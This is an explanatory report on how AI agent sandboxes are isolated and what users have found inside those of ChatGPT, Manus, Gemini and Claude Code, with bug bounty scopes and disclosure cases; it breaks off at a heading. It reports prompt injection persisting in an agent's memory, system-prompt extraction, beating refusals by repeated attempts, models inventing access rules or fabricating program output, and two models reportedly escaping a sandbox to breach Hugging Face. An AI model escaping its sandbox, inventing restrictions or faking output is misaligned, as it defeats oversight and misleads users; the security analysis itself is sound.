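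A sandbox also starts more slowly when its snapshot has to be downloaded from storage. Vercel found that the download could take from several seconds to tens of seconds, and made it two to five times faster by fetching the pieces in parallel. Some providers avoid the wait by keeping a pool of machines already running, which uses memory and processor time even when the machines are idle.

Saving a running machine can also hold up the agent. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured 1,072 milliseconds to save an E2B sandbox and 425 milliseconds to restore it, and the agent has to wait during both.

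Snapshots can carry one customer's data to another if the provider takes them at the wrong time. Segarra and colleagues state that a snapshot is safe to share between customers only if it contains no customer's code and nothing that such code could have influenced. Each restored machine also needs fresh random numbers, or two copies might generate the same secret key. DeepSeek, whose agents build many of its own training environments, similarly removes leftover data before saving each one so that the answers don't end up in the finished sandbox.

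### Limits, idle time and deletion

A program that endlessly starts copies of itself could use up a server's resources without escaping its container. Linux lets providers guard against this by capping each container's memory and processor time. A sample request in DeepSeek's report specifies 4 gigabytes of memory, four processor cores and a five-minute idle limit.

Most agents need far less capacity than they request, because they spend much of their time waiting for the model. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity on average. The company can therefore promise more capacity than it has, as long as each server can refuse new sandboxes when it is full. Memory and processor caps don't prevent every kind of overuse, though. One agent ran a command that printed text endlessly, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output.

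The median DeepSeek container lasted 17.4 minutes and the median microVM 15.5, but at least one in a hundred of each lasted more than three hours. If DeepSeek has to interrupt a training run, it pauses the sandboxes to free their memory. It freezes containers and moves their memory to disk, and it saves microVMs as snapshots and shuts them down. The sandboxes resume at the next request.

Commercial services may keep a sandbox for much longer. A Manus sandbox goes to sleep when nobody is using it and wakes with its files unchanged. Manus recycles the machine after 7 or 21 days, but it must keep copies of uploaded files and finished work elsewhere to be able to restore them.

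### What a lasting sandbox can leak

Long tasks need saved state. Bhardwaj once left Codex working towards a goal for about three days, and a single server failure could have wiped out work like that if nothing had been saved. Saved state also lets an agent return to an earlier point and try a different solution.

Because files persist in the sandbox, an intruder or a careless guest can also find more there. A collaborator on a Manus task may come across files the owner uploaded weeks earlier and has forgotten. Manus automatically disables connectors, its links to outside services, when collaboration begins. This protects the connected accounts, but not a password or access token that the owner has saved in a file.

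An attacker can also leave malicious content in a sandbox that persists between conversations. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection saved in an agent's memory or working folder may load again each time the agent starts. Deleting the sandbox after each conversation also deletes any injected files in it.

### One user, several tasks

A provider can isolate its customers from each other and still let one customer's tasks share a sandbox. ChatGPT had this problem until 2024. Users could run custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that someone, often a stranger, has set up with their own instructions and files. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* post reported that each user had a separate container, but the code from all of a user's GPTs ran in that one container.

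If a user uploaded a spreadsheet of personal finances to ordinary ChatGPT and later tried a stranger's GPT, that GPT could read or overwrite the spreadsheet. The shared container also exposed people who built GPTs for their own use. As soon as a private GPT ran code, ChatGPT copied its reference files into the container, where other GPTs could read them.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw to OpenAI in November 2023 and recommended a separate container for every GPT session. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem but did not answer later questions about its progress, and Embrace The Red published the details after more than 90 days. By then OpenAI had turned code execution off by default for new GPTs, and it fixed the flaw in May 2024.

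Cloud companies have good reasons to share resources within one customer's account. Segarra and colleagues examined records from Huawei's cloud and found an 80% chance that a customer already had another request running when a new one arrived. Sharing between customers is riskier, because a program may be able to infer a neighbour's data from small effects on the hardware they both use. In Segarra and colleagues' design, each program gets its own small virtual machine, but each customer's programs share a second machine that handles files and networking.

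That arrangement is reasonable when the customer trusts all the programs. But even the only user of an account may have an agent run instructions written by several people, as ChatGPT users did with custom GPTs. Manus runs tasks in separate virtual machines, which protects a user's other tasks if one goes wrong.

### Where the boundary failed

Outsiders can seldom judge how well a provider has isolated its sandboxes. Willison (2026) complained that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, and praised Anthropic's account in May as an exception. Anthropic reported that established components (gVisor, seccomp and the software that runs virtual machines) had held up across its products, but that components its own engineers wrote had failed. The most consequential incident involved a custom network proxy.

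Anthropic explains that skilled attackers have been testing the established components for years, so most of the obvious flaws are gone. Before launching code execution in claude.ai, it focused its security review on the newer parts around gVisor.

Older software can still be insecure, however. Several of Muse's pre-launch flaws came from Linux virtualisation software that is much older than Muse. Bhardwaj notes that programs have escaped from microVMs before, and he expects more escapes as models improve.

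## Why providers treat the contents as public

Isolation protects other systems from the sandbox but does not stop users from reading the files in their own sandbox. OpenAI, Google and Manus have all accepted that users will read them.

Providers treat only the material they put in the sandbox themselves as public. This includes the operating system, the program that receives the agent's commands and any instruction files. Providers assume that a user can read all of it and could post it online. Files that the user uploads, such as a spreadsheet, are still private from everyone else.

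### Statements from OpenAI and Manus

Paul McMillan, who had helped build OpenAI's Code Interpreter, stated this policy plainly in 2023. A user had posted on the forum LessWrong a list of rules that GPT-4 gave as its own and then broke, such as reading files from only one folder, and took this as a sign of weak security. McMillan replied that OpenAI had not placed its security boundaries in the Python interpreter or in the model, and that there was "nothing private or sensitive there, including the code we use to operate the service". He added that nobody would be surprised to see such things on a virtual machine rented from Amazon.

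McMillan also explained that some limits steered the model away from damaging the machine, and others kept users from accidentally crashing their own sandbox. The lack of internet access was meant to stop users from harming other people.

OpenAI left a README in the sandbox, a file that usually explains a system to newcomers. The blog post *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* reproduces the text, in which OpenAI thanked users for trying the plugin and explained that each of them had a separate system, so "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system".

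By late 2024, OpenAI had written the same position into its bug bounty rules. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quotes the passage, which excluded code execution inside the sandbox because it was "an intended product feature". Researchers who thought they had escaped had to send proof, and OpenAI listed signs that they were still inside, including a kernel version dated 2016. Willison found the passage more useful than the official documentation.

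Manus likewise compares its sandbox to a virtual machine bought from a cloud company. Users can view a task's files from a menu, and Manus suggests asking the agent for a compressed copy of all the code it has written. Manus also says that a program in the sandbox cannot reach the user's account or session data.

The comparison with a rented machine is a good guide to what users may do in a sandbox, but the contents differ. A rented machine normally starts with a standard operating system, and the customer adds the rest. An agent's sandbox also contains the provider's own software, which the provider may not have checked for secrets.

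### What the bug bounties reward

Companies pay the most for flaws that let an attacker out of the sandbox. In August 2026, Vercel offered researchers up to $50,000 per flaw for escaping a sandbox's microVM or defeating the firewall outside it, according to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026). Vercel reserved the highest awards for flaws that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Neither category included reading the files in one's own sandbox.

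The large AI companies' general bounty rules are less uniform. OpenAI now has separate security and safety programmes, as it announced in March (OpenAI, 2026). Google's AI bounty began in October 2025, when SecurityWeek described its scope. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* and Anthropic's May 2026 policy cover the respective companies' products.

| Programme | What can earn a reward | What normally earns nothing |
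|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security (2024 wording) | Running code outside the sandbox | Running code inside the sandbox |
| OpenAI, safety (March 2026) | Exposure of proprietary information; hijacking another user's agent | Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules |
| Google, AI products (October 2025) | Changing a victim's account or data; leaking sensitive information | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems as such |
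| Microsoft, Copilot (April 2026) | Flaws with a demonstrable effect on customers' security | Leaks of the system prompt; injections that affect only the attacker |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks and other problems with model output |

OpenAI's security rule is the only one in the table that deals directly with code in the sandbox. In November 2026, the company raised its bounties to as much as $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It still advertises running code as a feature, and its *Code Interpreter* documentation recommends the tool for data analysis, programming and mathematics.

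Google has long applied similar reasoning to web pages. It keeps certain domains for untrusted content, and under its general rules, getting a script to run on one of them counts as a bug only if the script affects sensitive user data. Its security team treated Gemini's Python sandbox similarly. At a Google hacking event in 2024, two outside researchers extracted the sandbox's Python code and thought they had found a leak. Carta (2025), in *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code*, recounts that Google had approved the code for exposure well before launch. Escaping the sandbox could have earned the researchers $100,000.

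Microsoft's bounty rules do not mention sandbox files, but Microsoft typically pays nothing for a leaked system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives its model. A separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, open to participants in an event in February and March 2026, had the same exclusion. A sandbox file that put no customer at risk would probably fail Microsoft's general test too, although its Copilot programme pays up to $12,000 for more serious "information disclosure".

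Anthropic's policy does not mention reading sandbox files either. Under its research guidelines, researchers should avoid accessing data stored on Anthropic's systems and should not keep anything they find. This advice suits database testing but is hard to apply to claude.ai, which runs code on Anthropic's servers and gives users the resulting files. A researcher who finds an odd file there has to guess whether looking at it was normal use.

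### From running code to reading files

Suppose a provider leaves a list of unreleased products in a sandbox and tells the model never to open it. A user has lost a spreadsheet on the disk and asks the agent to find it by its contents. The agent writes a search program that opens every file it can, including the list.

The operating system allows this because it checks which account the program runs under. It has no information about the provider's instructions to the model or the user's reasons for the search. If the agent's account can read a file, so can any program the agent runs under that account, whether the model wrote the program or the user uploaded it.

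A provider could deny that account permission to read the file, and the kernel would enforce this whatever the model does. But this offers little protection in a sandbox like Manus's, where the user can get root access and override the permission. Encrypting the file does not help either if a program in the sandbox has to decrypt it, because the key must then be in the sandbox too.

A model's refusal is weaker protection than a file permission because it depends on the text the model is given, and similar requests can get different answers. In *How we Rooted Copilot*, Bernard (2025) tested a Python sandbox that Microsoft had added to its business version of Copilot. Copilot usually ran the code he gave it but sometimes refused.

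Repeated attempts make the difference plain. If a model refuses 95% of requests for a file and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration. But someone trying to read the file needs to succeed only once and can then share it with everyone else. A working file permission, by contrast, keeps blocking requests however many times someone tries.

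The provider therefore has to keep anything secret on a machine where the user's code does not run. The sandbox can send requests to that machine but receives only the answers. According to Carta, Google treated code in Gemini's sandbox as untrusted and used a filter outside the sandbox for its requests to services such as Google Flights.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and open design

The reasoning is much older than AI agents. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that an army's cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key has to stay secret, and the army can change it easily. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their "open design" principle was that protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Outsiders can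 then examine the mechanism without weakening it. They also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret.

A sandbox's boundary should hold even against someone who has read every file inside. The makers of gVisor and Firecracker accept this requirement, since they publish the source code of the boundary itself.

Neither principle requires a provider to publish anything. A company can follow both and keep its design confidential, as long as the system would stay secure if the design leaked. Publishing doesn't prove quality either, because a program that anyone may inspect can still contain undiscovered flaws.

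The principles also apply only to the means of protection. The name of an unreleased product is not part of the sandbox's protection, so disclosing it can hurt the company without weakening the sandbox. Kerckhoffs's principle gives a provider no reason to think such a name is harmless or to leave it on a disk that users can read. Passwords, keys and customers' data need secrecy under either principle.

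### The case for showing less

Marco Figueroa, who manages a bug bounty for generative AI at Mozilla, found ChatGPT's file system in May 2024, when he asked it to tidy some Python code and got an error about a missing directory. He explored further and prepared to report his findings, hoping for as much as $20,000, but then read that they were out of scope. Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files* quotes him calling the exposure "a pure design flaw". Figueroa expected someone to eventually use such details to find an unknown vulnerability and break out of the sandbox, perhaps with the model's help.

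Figueroa (2024), in *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell*, also warned that people who can read a model's instructions might work out how its safeguards operate and write more effective malicious prompts. This objection is harder to answer than the one about escape, because open design assumes that the defender still has a secret key. A model's safeguards consist largely of training, written instructions and filters that work most of the time, so there is no key to change after a leak. An attacker who knows what the instructions cover can concentrate on what they leave out.

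Anthropic's own network proxy failed, which supports the case for hiding some details as a second layer of defence. A provider that expects some of its own components to fail has reason to make them harder to study, because readable code could help attackers find programming errors sooner. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves advised designers to compare the work needed to break a protection with the attacker's resources, though they doubted that anyone could estimate how long it takes to find a programming error.

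Outsiders can use readable code to work out where to look for a weakness, as the Gemini researchers did. The code they extracted described how the sandbox exchanged messages with Google's services. They used it to call some of those services directly and identified a function that looked as though it might read files on Google's internal systems. Google's security team checked and found that code in the sandbox could not reach that function.

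Models have also become much better at this kind of work since Figueroa's warning. Firerun reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and breached the AI company Hugging Face, using eight or nine previously unknown flaws in a server that stores software packages. The incident bears out his prediction about the model's help, but it is weaker evidence against readable sandboxes because the flaws were in a separate server.

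Google's rules for its ordinary services also seem to favour a second layer. In *Systems Sandboxing*, Google invites reports from researchers who run code on a service, even if a sandbox then stops them. It still wants to fix the flaw that let the code run, because the sandbox is meant to be a backup. With an agent, the provider invites the user to run code, so there is no earlier flaw to fix and the sandbox is the main defence.

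OpenAI told Dark Reading that it did not consider Figueroa's findings a vulnerability and that his research contained technical inaccuracies. In his own article, which is milder than the interview, Figueroa concluded that the sandbox was a deliberate design and not a security flaw, and he credited OpenAI with giving users useful transparency.

Much of what he could see was also of little use to an attacker, because ChatGPT's sandbox ran Debian, a free version of Linux that anyone can download and study. The provider's own code and the model's instructions deserve more concern, but the instructions often come from the harness and are never stored on the sandbox's disk. Users can sometimes extract them through conversation alone. Removing files from the sandbox would not prevent this, so safeguards have to work even against people who have read the instructions.

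The best answer to the second-layer argument is to distinguish removing files from hiding them. Figueroa's concern is a good reason to put less in the sandbox, since deleting a file the agent does not need gives an attacker less to study without making the sandbox less useful. But it is a poor reason to rely on users not looking. Hiding a file the agent does need is much less effective, because the agent's programs must still be able to open it. Google's sandbox code contained a string for detecting attempts to print the program, but the researchers still copied all of it. Hiding files can also interfere with ordinary work, since an agent that cannot inspect its environment will have trouble finding out why a program failed.

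### When the model forbids what the provider allows

Many users first learn about the sandbox's boundary from the model, which is often wrong. In 2023, GPT-4 regularly told users that it could read only one folder, although OpenAI expected users to look at the whole system. McMillan warned that the model was a poor source of information about its own limits. Many refusals that users took for security measures were unwanted behaviour that OpenAI was trying to remove.

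A model may refuse access to a file because the file is off limits, or because the provider told it to stay in one folder so that it does not damage the system. It may also be overcautious or have invented the rule. These refusals can look identical in the conversation, so users who get past one cannot tell from that alone whether they have bypassed a security control or corrected a mistake.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Hijacked the OpenAI Assistant Code Interpreter Successfully?*, a developer said he had taken over the tool and obtained a list of the server's files. When someone asked whether he had used a jailbreak, it turned out that he had just asked for the list, and another participant suggested that he read the README.

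A model also sometimes makes up the output of a program it never ran, so a convincing list of files doesn't prove that anyone has seen a real disk. Microsoft lists reports of such made-up output among those that typically earn no reward.

Mistaken bug reports waste some time, but wrongly trusting a model's refusal to reveal files can expose a third party's data. People who build custom GPTs may see the model decline to reveal their reference files and conclude that the files are safe. Figueroa told Dark Reading that people had put confidential information from their organisations into GPTs without realising that others could extract it. OpenAI pointed to its documentation for builders, which includes the advice "Don't include information you do not want the user to know" and a warning that users can download files when Code Interpreter is on. The warning is accurate, but builders who have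 not read it may rely on the model's refusals instead.

### Rewards for exposed proprietary information

OpenAI's safety bounty of March 2026 invites reports of model output that contains proprietary information about reasoning, and of "vulnerabilities that expose other OpenAI proprietary information". This seems at first to contradict treating the sandbox's contents as public. SecurityWeek reports that the programme follows the rules of the security bounty, with some additions.

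A user who opens the list of unreleased products in the earlier example has done something that OpenAI told users to expect in its README and its 2024 rules. They have also exposed proprietary information, which OpenAI now pays people to report. The user has done nothing wrong under either policy. Someone at the company made the mistake earlier by letting the list into the sandbox.

The two policies are compatible only if OpenAI keeps any proprietary material it wants to protect out of the sandbox. A secret found on the disk would then indicate a mistake in how the company prepared the machine, and OpenAI could reward the report without making the disk off limits. If engineers routinely put confidential material there, the company would be letting users read its secrets while paying others to report the leak.

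Confidential material can end up in a sandbox even after a security review. Google's security team had reviewed Gemini's sandbox and approved its contents. But Carta explains that an automated step in Google's build system added internal security definitions, which Google treats as highly confidential, to any program that seemed to need them. This program did not need them, but they went into the sandbox along with the approved code. The researchers found them in the finished program and reported them.

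Checking only the source code could miss such additions, so a provider has to inspect the finished disk image after every build. This inspection doesn't cover anything added after a task begins, such as the access tokens that Manus assigns to its users.

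## What users have found inside agent sandboxes

Most files in an agent's sandbox come from Linux, programming languages and free software libraries, which anyone can download. Outsiders have been more interested in what the provider added. They have published material from ChatGPT, Manus, Gemini and Claude Code, including files that providers had invited users to read and others that they plainly wanted to keep private.

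### ChatGPT's packages and instructions

When Figueroa explored ChatGPT's file system in 2024, he saw the usual Linux folders and one that held OpenAI's internal files. He could also upload, move and run files, Dark Reading reported. The sandbox contained many software packages, and users can look up the packages' names and version numbers because Debian and Python both record what is installed.

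The packages are there because the model's programs need them to read a spreadsheet or draw a chart. The list of packages can also help a user find out why a program works on her laptop but fails in ChatGPT. If it shows that the sandbox has an older version of the charting library, she can ask for a program that works with that version.

OpenAI meant users to see all this and had told them so in its README. An attacker could compare the version numbers with published lists of security flaws, but exploiting a flaw in a charting library would only give them control of a program in a sandbox where they can already run any program. Flaws in the kernel or in the software around the sandbox matter much more, and OpenAI has to fix those whether or not anyone can read the version numbers.

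It is less clear whether OpenAI meant users to see ChatGPT's standing instructions. These are often not on the disk, so users get the model to repeat them, and its version can contain mistakes or inventions that a copied file would not. OpenAI's invitation to look around covered files on the system and did not mention the instructions. OpenAI told Dark Reading that it saw no vulnerability, which suggests that it accepted their exposure, but not that it planned it.

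The Dark Reading article misleadingly describes another find, ChatGPT's "knowledge data", as the structure and guidelines that define how the model "thinks". In OpenAI's tool for building custom GPTs, "Knowledge" is the heading under which builders upload reference files. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, hold what it learned in training. The model does not run in the sandbox, so a user who copies every file there does not obtain its weights.

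### Files from the builders of custom GPTs

Those reference files are a harder case, because they belong to neither OpenAI nor the person reading them. A builder might upload a company's product catalogue so that a custom GPT can answer customers' questions about it. The file has to be in the sandbox so that a program there can search it. If the catalogue also listed wholesale prices, any customer who obtained the file would have them.

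OpenAI expected users to be able to read the files and had warned builders about it. Switching off Code Interpreter removes the easiest way to copy them in full. But OpenAI also warned on the upload screen that conversations "may include file contents", so the GPT may still quote the wholesale prices.

When Figueroa objected that builders did not realise this, OpenAI pointed to its warnings. That is a fair answer to a builder who ignored them, but it doesn't help a company whose employee uploaded its prices. Dark Reading reported that OpenAI's store had millions of custom GPTs, so even a small proportion of careless builders would expose many files. OpenAI turned code execution off by default for new GPTs, which probably protected more of them than the warnings did, because a default also covers people who don't read warnings.

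### Manus's runtime code and tool list

Manus had disclosed little about its technology when it opened an invitation-only preview in March 2025. On 9 March, The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) noted that the agent probably relied on existing language models, which the company had not named. The Decoder updated the article the next day, after an X user called Jian obtained the code that ran in the agent's sandbox and concluded that Manus was using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with 29 tools. One component was Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser. A complete overview of the tools and prompts soon appeared online.

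Yichao Ji, Manus's co-founder and chief scientist, replied that the code only received commands from the agents. Some program in the sandbox has to do this if the model runs elsewhere. He added that Manus had only lightly obfuscated the code, making it somewhat harder to read without changing what it did.

The code was lightly obfuscated, which suggests that Manus did not intend users to study it. But Ji did not treat its publication as a breach. He confirmed the basic design and volunteered that Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with several of its own fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Manus was also testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ji said the agent would not exist without open-source software and promised that Manus would release some of its own.

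Ji also explained that the sandbox did not contain the instructions for Manus's planning agent. Users deal only with an executor, the agent that carries out the work. Separate agents handle planning and background knowledge, and the executor can't see how they operate. If a user asks for a week's holiday in Japan, for example, the planner might divide the job into finding flights, choosing hotels and checking train times, then pass those steps to the executor. Someone who persuaded the executor to reveal everything would learn only the steps and the executor's own instructions.

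According to Ji, Manus divided the work this way to limit how much text each model has to process, so the privacy seems to have been a side effect. He said the division also explained why the prompts that people extracted with jailbreaks were usually hallucinations. Ji had an interest in discrediting leaked prompts, and outsiders couldn't compare them with the real ones. Still, his explanation follows from the design, because an agent asked for text it has never received can only refuse or make something up. Jian's findings were more reliable because they were based on code from the sandbox, and Ji confirmed the main conclusions.

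### Gemini's approved code and confidential definitions

The Gemini disclosure came out of a hacking event that Google held in Las Vegas in 2024. Google gave outside researchers early access to the next version of Gemini and documentation for its new features. Two of them, Carta and Justin Gardner, examined the sandbox in which Gemini ran Python. A member of Google's security team suggested that they look for data inside the sandbox that should not have been there, and they did this instead of trying to escape.

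The sandbox's main component was a 579-megabyte program, a custom version of Python with Google's own code packed inside. Only 22 of its files were written for Google's assistant. Some ran the user's programs and prepared charts for display, and others exchanged messages with services such as Google Flights and Google Maps.

Every sandbox contained this code, but it did not always work. When Gemini started a sandbox to carry out its own plan, such as finding the earliest flight from Toronto to New York, the code could reach the services the plan required. When a user started one by pressing a button to run Python, the code's requests got no response.

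Google's security team had approved the Python code for exposure well before launch, as the researchers learned after reporting it. The researchers had good reason to think it hadn't been approved, because the code came from Google's internal repository and included a feature that looked like a guard against copying. Google had added the feature to stop the code from being printed by accident, and had left it in.

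The confidential material was in the same program. Google's systems exchange data in formats that its engineers define in files called schemas. A schema for a flight booking might specify a passenger's name, a date and a price, but it would not contain any real bookings. One schema that Carta and Gardner found described how Google classifies user data. Carta names 16 others that concerned security, including the formats for credentials and permissions. The schemas contained no working passwords or personal data, but they gave outsiders a fairly detailed picture of how Google's internal systems fit together.

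Google's build system, the software that turns source code into a finished program, had added the definitions automatically in case the program needed them to enforce internal rules.

Google's security team worked with the two researchers during the event to establish what they had found, and Google gave them the event's Most Valuable Hacker award. Carta published the account in March 2025 and left out some of the extracted text for legal reasons.

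The title of that account says the researchers "leaked its source code (at least some part)", which overstates the find even with the qualification. A reader would take Gemini's source code to mean the software that trains or runs the model, or perhaps the model itself. The researchers obtained the code of an accessory tool for running Python, and Google had already approved its exposure. The files Google wanted to keep secret define data formats and contain none of the code that makes Gemini work. Carta is open about all of this in the article. This was still a real leak of confidential material, and Google had not known it was in the sandbox.

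### Claude Code on the web

In October 2025, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that runs on the company's servers. A day later, cw00h described its sandbox in *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web’s Sandbox*. The agent worked in a gVisor container inside a Google Cloud virtual machine. A supervisor program started and managed the other programs, and connections to the outside went through a proxy that required authentication.

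None of this was obviously confidential. cw00h was most surprised that Claude, which had seemed likely to refuse, helped with the inspection and summarised the results. Claude's cooperation suggests that Anthropic had not trained the model to protect its sandbox from inspection, but it is weak evidence of the company's policy, as a refusal would also have been.

Five months later, on 18 March, a software engineer writing as AprilNEA (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Hidden Vercel Competitor "Antspace"* that the service was running in a Firecracker microVM with four processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and a 252-gigabyte disk. The supervisor had the same name as the one cw00h had seen. Anthropic either had replaced gVisor with Firecracker in this product or was using both.

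AprilNEA also worked out how a session began. Anthropic had saved a snapshot of a machine that held little apart from the supervisor, and restored it 48.5 hours later for this session. During the restore, the host attached a disk with Ubuntu Linux and two much smaller disks. One, of about 64 megabytes, contained Claude Code, and the other, of about 12 megabytes, contained the program that prepares each session. Anthropic could presumably update Claude Code by replacing its disk, without creating a new snapshot.

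Several safeguards that shared snapshots require were also visible. The machine generated fresh random numbers after the restore, erased memory as programs released it, and removed access tokens from configuration files after use.

Some of AprilNEA's other conclusions are less certain. A counter on the main disk stood at 11, which AprilNEA took as a sign that 11 sessions had used the same image. But the counter records how many times a computer has attached the disk, and some of those times could have been when engineers were building and testing it. Even if 11 customers had used the image, they might not have shared any data, because copy-on-write can keep each sandbox's changes separate.

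The post's title refers to the discovery of Antspace, an application hosting service that Anthropic had not announced. A hosting service keeps a customer's finished website or app running on the provider's computers, which is Vercel's main business. The name Antspace appeared in one of Anthropic's own programs in the sandbox, apparently the one that prepares each session.

The program still contained its debugging information, including the original names of its functions and components. Engineers use these names to trace a crash to the right line of code, but most companies remove them before distributing a program because it runs just as well without them. Anthropic had left them in, which let AprilNEA reconstruct a good deal of how the program worked. Removing the names might not have hidden Antspace completely, because a program that connects to a service usually has to contain its address.

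The sandbox clearly needed the program, which prepared the session, but the program's mention of a hosting service is harder to explain. Most likely, Anthropic planned to let Claude Code publish the apps it built, and its engineers had already written some of the connecting code. Anthropic probably did not intend to reveal this, since companies rarely announce products through debugging information. But it has apparently never commented on AprilNEA's post, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic missed the name or saw it and considered it harmless.

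Leaked screenshots in April seemed to support the idea that a product was coming. Ben Sherry, a reporter at the business magazine Inc., wrote that an X user had posted images on 12 April of what they said was a new Claude feature for building complete apps. The user compared it to Lovable, a Swedish service that creates apps from written descriptions. Dataconomy's *Leaked screenshots reveal Anthropic’s secret full-stack app builder* listed live previews and built-in databases among the Claude feature's capabilities. Antspace would be an obvious place to run such apps, but that connection is a guess, and the screenshots were unconfirmed.

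Antspace does not seem to have launched, at least under that name. Late in November, Anthropic's *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026) introduced a way to install small Claude-made apps on a computer. The page's product menu listed more than a dozen Claude products and features, but not Antspace. Anthropic may have given up the project, renamed it or kept it for internal use.

AprilNEA's phrase "hidden Vercel competitor" was therefore premature. A name in a program is good evidence that engineers wrote code for something, but much weaker evidence that the company will sell it. AprilNEA's post also says at the start that AprilNEA was building ArcBox, a platform that would compete with other sandbox and hosting companies, which gave AprilNEA a professional reason to read the name as a commercial plan.

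### How private material gets in

Build systems can easily include unneeded files by accident, because these files break nothing and can stay there until an outsider finds them. When a needed file is missing, the program fails and an engineer fixes it the same day. Engineers therefore tend to design build systems that include too much, as Google's did.

Debugging material is a common source of such leaks because engineers need it every day and customers almost never do. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that, less than two weeks after AprilNEA's post, Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a public update of the downloadable Claude Code. The file exposed about 500,000 lines of source code and several unreleased features. The mistake was similar, although that leak didn't involve a sandbox.

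A provider might try to catch these errors by comparing the files in each new disk image with a list of the files it expects. This would detect a stray document, but it would not have detected Google's definitions, because they were inside a program that belonged on the disk. To find them, Google would have had to search all 579 megabytes of the program, including a great deal of material that its reviewers had not written or read.

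Anthropic's case needs a different check. Antspace may have been an ordinary name to the engineers who worked on the program, and a reviewer who had never heard of it had no reason to suspect it. To catch it, someone would have to search the finished program for the names of unannounced products, using a list that would itself be confidential and need constant updating. Removing debugging information from the program customers receive is easier, because engineers can store it on the company's own servers and consult it there after a crash. A provider can also avoid part of the problem by running the harness outside the sandbox, which leaves less of its software for users to read.

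### Intended, tolerated and accidental disclosure

In the table below, a disclosure is intended if the provider decided in advance that users could read the material. It is tolerated if the provider did not invite anyone to read it but accepted its exposure afterwards. It is accidental if the provider did not know about the disclosure or did not want it.

The evidence for these judgements varies in strength. A company embarrassed by a leak can say it meant the material to be public, so a statement made before the leak is stronger evidence. OpenAI's README was already on the disk when Figueroa accessed the sandbox. Google's approval also came before the discovery, but the public knows of it only through Carta. Ji's explanation came after Jian's discovery. Anthropic has given no explanation, so its two entries are inferences.

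The categories describe the provider's intentions, which may differ from those of the material's owners. OpenAI knew that users could download the files attached to a custom GPT, but some people who built custom GPTs didn't know this. A working password or key would not fit the table, because a provider has to cancel it immediately, however it got into the sandbox.

| Artefact | Where users found it | Why it was there | Disclosure | Provider's response |
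|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed packages and system files | ChatGPT | The agent's programs need them | Intended | Not a vulnerability |
| README | ChatGPT | To explain the sandbox to users | Intended | None needed |
| The model's standing instructions | ChatGPT | To guide the model; often not stored on the disk | Tolerated | Not a vulnerability |
| Builders' reference files | Custom GPTs | The GPT answers questions from them | Intended by OpenAI, accidental for some builders | Pointed to its warnings |
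| Runtime code and tool list | Manus | To receive the agents' commands | Tolerated | Confirmed the design and added details |
| Python code for running programs and contacting services | Gemini | The sandbox needs it to work | Intended | Had approved it before launch |
| Internal data definitions | Gemini | An automated build step added them | Accidental | Treated them as confidential and gave the finders an award |
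| Supervisor program and signs of the isolation method | Claude Code on the web | To start and manage the agent's programs | Probably tolerated | No known comment |
| Name of an unannounced hosting service | Claude Code on the web | Part of a program that still had its debugging information | Probably accidental | No known comment |

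## What disclosure costs a provider and gives to others

The best evidence of how disclosure harms a provider is Anthropic's leak of Claude Code's source code, which did not involve a sandbox. The update of 31 March 2026 included a source map, a debugging file that engineers use to turn compressed code back into the readable original. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the file gave access to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. By comparison, the Gemini sandbox contained 22 files written for Google's assistant, and the sandbox of Claude Code on the web revealed the name of one unannounced service.

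A disclosure can reveal a provider's product plans, give rivals engineering to copy, help attackers and damage the provider's reputation. The Claude Code leak risked all four on a much larger scale than any of the sandbox cases.

### Takedowns and rewrites

Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release, denied that the leak was a security breach, and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the model's weights did not leak either, and that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

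Anthropic withdrew the update, but a post on X linking to the code drew more than 30 million views, according to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026). The company then sent GitHub a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. The request named one project and claimed that most copies of it were infringing too, so GitHub removed the whole network of 8,100 related projects. A day later, Anthropic asked GitHub to restore all but the named project and 96 copies, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026). A spokesperson said the request had reached further than intended because the network included Anthropic's own public Claude Code project, according to TechDaily's *AI Firm's Source Code Leak Raises Concerns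 Over Handling of Sensitive Info*.

Rewritten versions were harder to remove than exact copies. One developer used OpenAI's Codex to translate the program into Python and published the result as Claw-Code. By 2 April, more than 142,000 GitHub users had starred it, which is similar to bookmarking. IANS's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026) concluded that the takedowns had failed and that rewrites kept the program's design effectively public.

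### Product plans

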